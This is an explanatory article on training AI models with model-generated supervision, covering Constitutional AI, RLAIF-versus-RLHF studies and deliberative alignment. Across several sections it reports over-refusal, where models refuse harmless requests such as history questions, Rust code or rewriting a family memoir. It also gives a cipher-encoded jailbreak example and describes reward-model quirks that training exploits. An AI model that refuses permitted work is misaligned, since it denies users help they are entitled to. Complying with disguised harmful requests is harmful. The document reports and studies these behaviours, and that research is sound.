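# Which alignment properties can be taught with model-generated data, and which cannot

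## What counts as model-generated supervision, and what do people still supply?

Alignment means making an AI model behave as people want it to, for example by helping with ordinary requests, declining dangerous ones, telling the truth and judging fairly. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers shape their behaviour through training, for which a person or a model has to write example answers, choose the better of two answers, and spell out what a good answer contains.

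At first people did all of this, because no model could do it well enough. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) dates the change to models of the GPT-4 class, which could write and grade answers reliably. Price was also a major reason for replacing people with models. Lambert estimates that one human judgement about which answer is better costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while the same judgement from a leading model costs less than a cent.

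Model-generated data is training material that an AI model, rather than a person, has written, revised, labelled or selected. Large AI companies use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, and OpenAI lists synthetic data in its public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data. Such data may be cheap without being good enough for a given purpose. For example, it might teach a model to refuse harmful requests but be no use for teaching it what a particular person finds moving.

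### How a model is trained

Suppose a user writes: "I have taken prednisone for six months and I want to stop today. How do I do it?" Prednisone is a steroid. After months of taking it, the body makes less of its own equivalent hormone, so stopping all at once can be dangerous, and doctors normally lower the dose in steps. A good answer explains this and helps the user arrange a gradual reduction with a doctor. A model could easily get this wrong by telling the user to go ahead or by refusing to talk about medicine.

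In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It picks up grammar, facts and many medical opinions, both sound and unsound. It does not yet answer questions. Given the prednisone message, it might well continue the text as a forum thread instead of replying.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers to example questions, after which it replies to the user. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that qualities such as tone or safety rarely come down to one correct answer, and that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

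A reward model makes use of such comparisons. Annotators (people paid to label data) look at two answers to the prednisone question and pick the better one. From many choices like this a second model learns to give any answer a score *r*. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, annotators should pick each about half the time. If A scores 2 points higher, they should pick A about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters. If both answers were dangerous, the less dangerous one is still preferred, and the comparison doesn't record that both were bad.

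In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty, with strength τ, holds the model near its starting point so that it does not run off after quirks in the scores. Liu and colleagues give the solution to this problem in closed form:

$$\pi^*(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\,r/\tau}$$

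The trained model's probability of giving an answer is the starting model's probability, scaled up or down according to the score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges that formula to express the difference between two answers' scores in terms of how far training has raised the probability of each answer. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry equation removes the need for a separate reward model, so the developer can train directly on pairs, raising the probability of the preferred prednisone answer relative to the rejected one.

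Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes only the source of the comparisons. An AI judge, a language model instructed to score, rank or check answers, replaces the annotator and compares the two prednisone replies. The equation now uses the probability that the judge prefers A instead of the probability that a person does. AI labels also work in DPO. Because the mathematics is the same whoever makes the comparisons, any difference in the finished model has to come from the labels.

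### The kinds of generated data

Besides preference labels, a model can supply demonstrations, which are the most straightforward kind of supervision. A model, usually a stronger one, writes a good reply to a question about prednisone, and the model in training learns to reproduce it. Lambert thinks generated demonstrations have largely replaced human-written ones because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems.

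In a revision, the model improves its own earlier answer. For example, it drafts "just stop taking it", receives a written principle about not endangering the reader, criticises the draft against that principle and rewrites it. The process can be repeated with different principles, and only the final version goes into the training set, paired with the original question. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, uses both these revisions and AI preference labels.

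With preference labels, the judge only picks between replies and writes nothing for the other model to imitate. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. Two annotators may disagree about the prednisone replies because one of them was tired. An AI judge biased towards long answers will favour them in pair after pair, and these errors do not average out because they all go in the same direction.

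Rubrics break the judgement into parts. A rubric for the prednisone question might give five points for warning that sudden stopping is dangerous, three for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, and one for asking about the current dose, and subtract two for giving a schedule as though it were a prescription. Lambert reproduces a prompt for science questions that tells a model to write seven to twenty such items, each with its own weight. A judge checks the answer against the list, and the result is the reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in fields with no automatic check. A model can write the rubric or apply it, but doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the other well.

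Generated documents are less like conversations. A model may rewrite existing web text. For example, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) includes a prompt for turning any document into a full article in Wikipedia-style English. A model may also write something new, such as an explainer on coming off steroids or a story in which an AI system deals sensibly with a frightened patient. Developers usually train a model on such texts before teaching it to chat.

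A model can also provide supervision by filtering existing text. For example, a classifier might remove every forum post that urges people to quit steroids overnight. People wrote all the text that remains, but a model determined what the next model would be trained on. Anthropic names classification among its filtering methods for Fable 5.1. "Model-generated" is an odd name for filtered text, but the selection has the same kind of influence as a label.

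### What people still supply

Even if a developer hires no annotators and uses models to write the demonstrations and compare the answers, the training still depends on a great deal of human input.

Some of what people supply is in the judge's pretraining text. To decide whether "just stop taking it" is harmful, the judge needs a concept of harm, which it gets mostly from what people have written. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators are for, treats the judge's verdict as evidence, drawn from that text, about what a word means and how people apply it. The developer has replaced the opinions of a few hired annotators with those of a vast number of writers who didn't know their work would be used this way.

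People also choose the principles. Coyne notes that these tend to carry more of the designers' preferences than instructions to annotators do. An annotator may be told little more than "avoid harmfulness", while a constitution (a written statement of the principles or character a model should follow) is much more specific. Removing annotators can therefore give the designers more influence. That influence is considerable because, as Anthropic reported in January 2026, Claude uses its constitution to construct many kinds of training data.

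A model can write thousands of new prompts from a few seed examples, but a person chose the seeds or the sources they came from. If no prompt is about stopping a medicine, for example, the judge never compares two answers on that topic, and the model being trained has to rely on what it learned elsewhere.

People also choose the starting model, and that choice strongly affects the result. In the formula for RLHF, an answer's final probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model. An answer that the starting model would almost never give therefore needs a very high score to become likely, and in practice the model may never produce it during training. Very often the starting model has already been trained on human demonstrations or comparisons, so "no human labels" can mean only that the last stage used none.

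Much the same is true of the choice of generator, the model that writes or judges. Two judges given the same principle can apply it differently, and each was shaped by its own human data, so a developer who chooses a judge is also choosing the human data that shaped it.

Finally, people decide what counts as success. Lambert writes that models can do the scoring, but that people still have to create the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and their correct answers. Developers adopt someone's values as the standard even if they never consider whose, and *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting the use of AI judges, recommends that users consider this.

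All this describes the extreme case. In practice, companies still pay people for labels. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes outside workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave).

### Supplying a standard and applying it

For a request like "Is this sum correct?", arithmetic fixes the standard, meaning the rule for what counts as a good answer, and a judge only has to apply it. For "Which of these poems would I like?", the standard is the taste of the person asking. A judge that knows nothing about that person can't work out their taste, however skilled it is with poetry. It can pick the poems most readers like, and might do that very well, but that answers a slightly different question.

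The prednisone reply has parts of both kinds. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates things that a preset rule can check, such as dose arithmetic, from things that take interpretation, such as whether a doctor's note captured what mattered in a visit. If the reply includes a schedule for reducing the dose, a rule can check the arithmetic. Judging whether the reply makes the danger clear takes interpretation, though medical knowledge settles most of it. Medical knowledge does not settle how hard to press a competent adult who has heard the risks and still wants to stop, so somebody has to take a position on that.

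Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps show what an AI judge could take over. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement, answering as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, in which case their decision counts because of who they are, typically a representative group, even if nobody can show it to be correct. An AI judge can clearly extend a designer's judgement to new cases, and it can provide good evidence. Authority is harder to transfer because, on Coyne's account, it rests on things such as representation and consent, and an accurate prediction of what people would decide is still not their decision. Coyne does not entirely rule out an AI judge having authority, since it may in some sense draw on community standards in its pretraining text, but nobody selected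 the writers of that text to represent anyone. One variant of Constitutional AI avoids this difficulty by having a representative outside group choose the principles, which the model then applies.

Agreement between judges therefore suggests that they are right when the task is arithmetic, but not when it is recommending poems. Users have different tastes in poetry, so ten judges that recommend the same poem to every user are doing the job badly.

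Supplying a standard and applying it are harder to separate than the sum and the poem suggest. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that a judge given an open-ended principle cannot simply apply it. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to the physical danger of stopping prednisone or to the distress of a patient who gets no help. It is also vague, because even if everyone agrees that it means physical danger, no one has said how much is too much. The judge has to settle both points to reach a verdict, so it supplies a little of the standard each time, usually without anyone noticing or having a chance to object. Tighter definitions deal with the ambiguity but leave many borderline cases unresolved. They think agreement among judges would not help either, because it would only make one of several readings look like the only one. One practical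 remedy they discuss is to run the judge on several paraphrases of the same policy and, when the verdicts differ, send the case back to the people who wrote the policy.

I think most developers would concede that this objection is right about words like "harmful" and "fair", and it turns the distinction into a matter of degree.

Checking a sum leaves no room for judgment, deciding whether a response is harmful leaves some, and rating poems leaves a great deal. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recommends dividing the work along these lines: experts state what matters before any model makes a suggestion, models apply the criteria at scale, and people make open-ended decisions about values. This is a sensible default, but whether people need to keep doing all of their part probably depends on the property being taught.

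### Three tests of whether generated data is enough

"Enough" can mean at least three things. The most common test compares AI labels with human labels. A developer trains two models from the same starting point on the same prompts, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and shows people the answers side by side without saying which is which. The generated data passes if people rate its model at least as highly. This is a relative test, so matching poor human labels doesn't show that the generated data is good. It also relies on raters being able to recognize a good answer. Most people couldn't say whether a schedule for reducing prednisone is safe, and they may prefer whichever one sounds more confident. This is a serious weakness when the goal is truthfulness, and it is part of the appeal of labels that a model makes without human help.

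Another test is whether the behaviour holds in situations unlike the training data. The user might ask about prednisone in Portuguese, or forty messages into a conversation about something else. Or the model might be working as an agent, with access to a pharmacy's website and a request to cancel the repeat prescription. Liu and colleagues explain why success in situations similar to the training data is weak evidence that the behaviour will hold elsewhere. A reward model learns from one collection of answers, but training another model against it changes which answers that model gives. Training favours answers with high scores, including those the reward model has scored too high by mistake. A reward model can therefore predict existing labels well and still be wrong about the answers that training favours.

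The remaining test is whether the behaviour survives further training, since most models are trained further after alignment training. The developer may train the model on code, or a hospital may fine-tune it on its own records. The model passes if it still gives the careful prednisone answer afterwards.

A model's behaviour can be popular with raters, carry over to new situations, or survive later training without doing the other two. Suppose a model has learned to end every medical reply with advice to see a doctor. Raters like this, but when the model is operating a pharmacy's website, it has no reply to add the advice to, and it cancels the prescription. A model that refuses all medical questions behaves the same way in every language and setting, but people rate it badly. Even a behaviour that people like and that carries over to new situations may not last, because the penalty in RLHF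 deliberately keeps the model close to its starting point. The behaviour may therefore rest on a small change that later training can undo. Bad habits can also last, so durability alone doesn't show that a behaviour is good.

A model trained on human labels can also fail in a new setting or lose its caution after further training on code. Such a failure is evidence against generated data in particular only if a model trained on human labels does better under the same conditions.

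## Can a model learn to refuse harmful requests without human labels of harm?

A model can learn to refuse plainly harmful requests without human labels of harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) showed this with models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The method still required a lot of other human work, and it is better at teaching a model to refuse than at teaching it when refusing is a mistake.

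### Critique and revision

The starting model had been trained with human feedback for helpfulness alone, so it would help with almost any request. Bai and colleagues gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In their main example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack.

The researchers then asked the same model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in what it had just written. It replied that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite its answer without the harmful content, the model advised strongly against the idea and mentioned the legal risk. Training on only the question and the rewrite teaches a model to give the better answer without first writing a critique.

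Each principle pairs a request for a critique with a request for a revision. The team wrote 16 principles, many of them nearly the same, and drew one at random for each round. Four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts gave about 730,000 revisions. The team then trained a fresh pretrained model on these revisions with SFT, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even from the largest model, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique. Only the smaller models clearly needed one. Later rounds added little and could raise irrelevant concerns. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model's first revision already advised against theft and suggested food banks. In its fourth critique, the model objected that talk of the law might be too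 intense for young children, though nothing in the question suggested that a child was asking. Its fourth revision therefore dropped the warning that theft is illegal.

### AI comparisons

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a pretrained language model judged them. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and one principle from a second list of 16. One of these principles is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give.

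If the judge gave response A a probability of 70%, the researchers used 70% as the label. This worked much better than all-or-nothing labels, probably because the judge's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. The researchers then combined the AI labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness to train a single reward model, and ran reinforcement learning exactly as in RLHF.

The team also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. This made it more accurate but far too confident, because a judge that has just argued for A gives A a probability close to 100%. They crudely fixed this by forcing every label into the range from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry equation, a 99% label trains the reward model to score A about 4.6 points above B, while a 60% label trains it toward a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the final model gave more extreme answers.

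### What the 2022 tests found

Before relying on an AI judge, Bai and colleagues checked whether one could recognise the better of two answers. They used 438 comparison questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already scored well over 90% on the 221 questions taken from earlier work, so the team wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Larger models did better, and step-by-step reasoning helped the larger ones considerably. The trend suggested that models a little above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Anthropic's researchers had written the questions and decided the correct answers, so a high score means the model agrees with those researchers.

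Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at a time and picked the better reply at each turn, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. Models trained with AI feedback scored as more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm, both overall and at any given level of helpfulness. Having the judge reason step by step made the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

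This comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. They came from an earlier project in which workers had simply picked the less harmful answer, and "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless, so the labels rewarded evasion. For the new test the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question and explained its objections. The human-labelled model therefore lost partly because its annotators had followed different instructions. The developers had changed the standard as well as who applied it, and the Elo scores cannot separate the two effects. (Google researchers later found a gap in the same direction, with 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human ones.)

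Bai and colleagues report that too much reinforcement learning led models to scold users or add the same reassurance to most answers. One such model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then told the questioner, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reward model evidently gave this sort of warmth high scores, and training exaggerated it. One remedy was to rewrite the principles so that the judge would avoid preachy or accusatory answers, so a person first had to read the outputs and dislike them.

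### The human input that stayed

The largest remaining human contribution was 135,296 comparisons of which answer was more helpful. These matter for refusal too, because a model trained only to be harmless can succeed by refusing everything, and the helpfulness labels discourage that. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually do without these labels but did not try to.

People also wrote 42,496 of the attack prompts. A model wrote the other 140,335 by imitating examples, along with nearly a million more attack and helpfulness prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. The model that produced the first answers, critiques and revisions had already been trained with RLHF to be helpful. Researchers wrote sample critiques and revisions by hand because the model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse. They also wrote the principles, which they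 admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way.

None of this told the model which answers were harmful, so it is true that the method used no human labels of harm. The attack prompts were close to being such labels, however, because crowdworkers had written them to provoke bad behaviour, so a prompt's presence in the collection marked it as suspicious. The collection probably contained few questions that only look dangerous, the kind that models later got wrong.

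### Why refusal suits the method

The model that recommended VeryEasyHack could explain what was wrong with its advice when asked a moment later. It already had the relevant knowledge, but its helpfulness training had taught it to comply, and the user hadn't asked whether complying was a good idea. Recognising harm in a finished answer is easier than avoiding it while writing one. Constitutional AI trains the model to apply the judgement it already has without being prompted.

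It also helps that the rule can be stated in one sentence and that people mostly agree about clear cases. Bai and colleagues tested whether models could tell harmful conversations from ethical ones on 254 examples that two people had placed at the very top or bottom of the scale for harm. This is a reasonable test of whether a model has the concept, but it leaves out the middle of the scale.

Mistakes in the critique also do little harm. A muddled critique of the wifi answer would still lead to a rewrite that declines to help, and a refusal is easy to write.

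A replication on a much smaller model suggests how far this tolerance goes. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the method to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Llama wrote its own critiques and revisions, about 10,000 of which were used for SFT. GPT-4o, a far stronger model, then chose between pairs of Llama's answers, and 5,000 of those choices were used for DPO. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. Scores on a general test of conversation also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, with most of the loss in the second turn.

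The small model also began to end its answers with the same cheerful goodbye and smiley over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse and concludes that only larger models can improve themselves this way. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because Zhang traced the fault to repeated emojis in Llama's revisions, which a simple filter could have removed, but did not train a model on cleaned data to test this. The experiment shows that a weak generator can pass on its flaws along with its refusals. It is weaker evidence about whether a weak model can judge harm, because GPT-4o did the judging in the second stage.

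### When refusing is the mistake

One of Zhang's examples shows how needless refusals get into the training data. A user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective and got away with it. Llama begins a list with John Dillinger, which poses little danger. The critique identifies nothing offensive but flags the word "effective" as suggesting admiration, and the revision replaces the history with a lecture on crime. In the second stage, GPT-4o compares a flat refusal with another lecture and picks the refusal as less harmful. That choice is defensible under the principle it was given, which covered only toxicity and bias, but the resulting data teaches the model not to answer a history question.

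Models have long refused harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. XSTest, an early benchmark, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OR-Bench's tests of 32 models, safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in large models, which refused to write code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where the word is an ordinary technical term. Smaller versions of those models answered the request.

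Weidener and colleagues measured how often models refuse biology prompts in May 2026. They built 47 sets of three prompts. Each set described one protein-design task with three different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal control. Given the same prompts, 19 models had refusal rates ranging from 0.1% to 94.6%.

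A low refusal rate is not necessarily good, since some of those requests may deserve a refusal. The researchers therefore also used Youden's *J*, which is the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of wrong ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at identifying the risky prompts. *J* still depends on someone's view of what deserves refusal. For example, one prompt in the riskiest group asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which someone developing an antidote would want.

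Refusal rates can also depend on the service around a model, so even a perfectly trained model could appear to refuse too much. Almost all of the Claude refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that they came from this service and not from the model itself. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 has separate classifiers that deliberately block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity work to leave a margin of safety.

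The trade-off between safety and over-refusal does not seem to be fixed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

### Reasoning over a written policy

Part of the early difficulty was that the model being trained never saw the rules. Constitutional AI uses its principles only to shape the labels, so the model has to infer from thousands of examples which requests to refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the policy itself.

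OpenAI trains a model to follow a safety policy written by people, without using human labels of the model's answers. It starts with a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before it answers, and trains it to be helpful using no safety data. It then adds the relevant part of the policy to each prompt and has the model reason about the policy before answering. A reward model with access to the policy filters out bad examples. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its answers.

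In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask what payment method to use for a pornography site so that the police can't trace the payments. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it, reviews the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI found that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer safe requests. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from that training.

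Deliberation does not help much if the policy has the model consider the wrong question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two requests for the same information, the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The second sounds slightly more sinister. The o3 model, which had been trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second.

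For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced that choice with three options: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, or a refusal that offers something useful instead. The reward for an answer is its helpfulness *h* multiplied by its safety *s*, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a complete set of instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that points to licensed training might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore earns the most reward by being as helpful as it can while staying safe.

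Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. The new safety training made answers safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It also made the model more helpful. This is better evidence than the o1 results because the two models compared differed only in their safety training. However, OpenAI's staff had also rewritten the policy to depend on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, instead of whether the user wanted advice on wrongdoing. An AI judge could have applied the old policy perfectly without producing the new one.

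Borderline requests remain difficult. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on matched versions of the same task with different apparent intentions, and found that some switched between helping and refusing after a minor change of wording. Keeping an answer abstract did not always make it safe. A model can also ask about the user's purpose. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about where a request is heading earlier in a conversation than previous models did.

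### How consistently models read the same rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much judges differ when they apply the same written rule. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution at the time and had five models decide whether answers in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, one about recognising a right to equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in more than 85%.

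Those figures sound worse than they are. One dissenter out of five breaks unanimity, so if each judge independently took the majority's usual view 90% of the time, the panel would still split in about 41% of cases. To split in 85%, each judge would have to depart from that view almost a third of the time, which is a lot. The original rules were for choosing the better of two answers, and He and colleagues turned them into absolute requirements, which may also have made judging harder. It is not obvious, for example, whether an answer about a spreadsheet formula "clearly recognises" a right to equality.

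*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) found that two different models applying the same principle favoured the same answer 72.2% of the time, while one model applying it repeatedly agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. Switching models therefore lowers agreement by about eight points, but a single model's inconsistency already lowers it by almost 20.

Longer and more detailed rules do not stop models from disagreeing about what complies. Zhang, Sleight and their co-authors gave three leading models OpenAI's full Model Spec, its long public rulebook for model behaviour, and asked them whether 5,000 answers complied. Pairs of models agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had designed the questions to set one value against another, so agreement on everyday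 requests is probably higher.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis for friends on social media, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the refusal as compliant because the rulebook lets a model push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation because the rulebook lets users transform their own material. Both readings have support in the text. Zhang and colleagues also found requests for which no answer could comply, because helping would break a safety rule and refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions.

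Adding more principles helps little. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had little effect on harmlessness, and *C3AI* (2025) built an effective constitution from 15 of an original 58 principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of these methods, recommends pairing open-ended principles such as "be just" with varied examples. Anthropic's 2026 constitution goes some way towards this by explaining the reasons for its rules.

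He et al. borrowed a different remedy from the courts and told the model judges how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly by their literal wording or broadly by their purpose. On the five most disputed rules, most of these instructions made the judges agree more often. The developer still has to choose the instruction, and a broad reading of "harm" would probably produce a model that refuses more.

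## How do models trained on AI preferences compare with those trained on human preferences?

People like the two kinds of model about equally, at least for summaries and helpful conversation. Constitutional AI did not settle this, because its human and AI labels followed different instructions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison at Google, using human and AI labels for the same pairs of answers.

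The pairs came from public datasets that people had labeled. One held 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Two others each held over 40,000 conversations in which annotators had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful reply. The researchers had PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose model, label the same pairs again. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and used the reward models to train copies of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

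### From a prompt to a reward

The labelling prompt for summaries starts by defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like the instructions an annotator would get. It then gives the post and the two summaries, and asks the judge model to explain which summary is better. The researchers add the explanation to the prompt, end it with "Preferred Summary=", and record the probability that the model would continue with "1" or with "2".

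The order of the summaries affects which one the judge prefers. When the researchers swapped the two, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first, while PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. The researchers therefore showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 90% when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The label for A is then 75%, a soft label like those in Constitutional AI. The reward model learns from it by minimising

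$$\text{loss} = -0.75\,\ln \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.25\,\ln \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a gap in scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.56 when A leads by 1.1 points and rises to 0.80 when A leads by 3, so training settles on a modest lead. A human label in these collections only names the winner, which amounts to 100%, so it always pushes the two scores further apart.

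### What the raters preferred

Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers from the finished models. The baseline is the small model after SFT alone.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately. They rated 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the baseline. The experiment doesn't show why AI labels scored higher.

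A good part of the gain on summaries came from writing longer ones. The baseline's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. After a statistical correction for length, raters preferred the model trained on human labels to the baseline only 61% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels 59% of the time. On a fourth dataset, of preferences from Stanford, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

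The AI labels looked worse when used to train reward models. The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted people's choices between summaries 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. But the test choices came from the same pool of people who supplied the human training labels, so some of the human-label model's advantage may come from learning that pool's habits. Accuracy on existing labels is evidently a poor predictor of how much people will like the final model.

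Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, excluding the cost of training annotators. That is less than a tenth of the cost for about the same result. They still think labels from carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Small judges and direct scores

A judge no larger than the model in training also worked. With Extra-Small doing the labelling, raters preferred the trained model to the baseline 68% of the time, though this judge agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, compared with 78% for PaLM 2 Large. Averaging its labels over both orders of the summaries probably helped a lot, because position bias, the judge's worst flaw, then weakened the labels instead of reversing them. For example, if a judge gives 90% to whichever summary comes second, the averaged label is 50%, which trains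 the reward model to treat the two summaries as equally good.

Lee and colleagues also tried a variant called direct RLAIF, which has no reward model to become outdated as training changes the answers. During training, the judge rates each new answer *y* to a request *x* from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating weighted by probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \times P(i \mid y, x)$$

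Suppose the judge gives one answer a 20% chance of a rating of 6, 50% of 7 and 30% of 8. Its weighted score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Another answer with chances of 30%, 60% and 10% for the same ratings would score 6.8. The most likely rating for both is 7, but the first has a higher weighted score. The researchers then rescale scores to run from −1 to 1, so 7.1 becomes about 0.36.

On summaries, raters preferred the directly scored model to the baseline 74% of the time, and to the model trained using Extra-Small and a reward model 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, they preferred it to the baseline 66% of the time, and in that test the judge and the starting model were the same model. That model could recognise better answers than it usually gave, like the model that could criticise its own wifi-hacking advice.

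### Was the gain only a better teacher?

Even if AI labels work as well as human ones, preference labels may not have been needed. PaLM 2 Large could instead have written summaries for the small model to copy. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this alternative on instruction-following in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers of open models often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher, which writes the demonstrations, and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic, which chooses between answers. Training on the critic's choices seemed to help a great deal, but it was also the only stage at which the model learned from GPT-4.

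The researchers compared two ways of using GPT-4 on the same set of prompts. In the usual recipe, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then from GPT-4's preferences on the other 90%. In the control, it learned to reproduce GPT-4's answers to all of them. The extra demonstrations alone would not have given the control much of an advantage, since training on demonstrations for 100% of the prompts instead of 10% had added little in an earlier test.

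Training on GPT-4's preferences improved most of the models substantially compared with training on GPT-3.5's answers. Training on GPT-4's answers worked as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 in both roles. The test even favoured the preference-trained models, because the model that supplied the preferences also graded the final answers, using the same prompt.

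The RLHF formula suggests a reason, which is that preference training reweights answers the starting model already gives. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with 100 possible answers ranked from worst to best. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Labeling the student's answers identifies the best of these mediocre ones, while copying the teacher trains the student directly on better answers.

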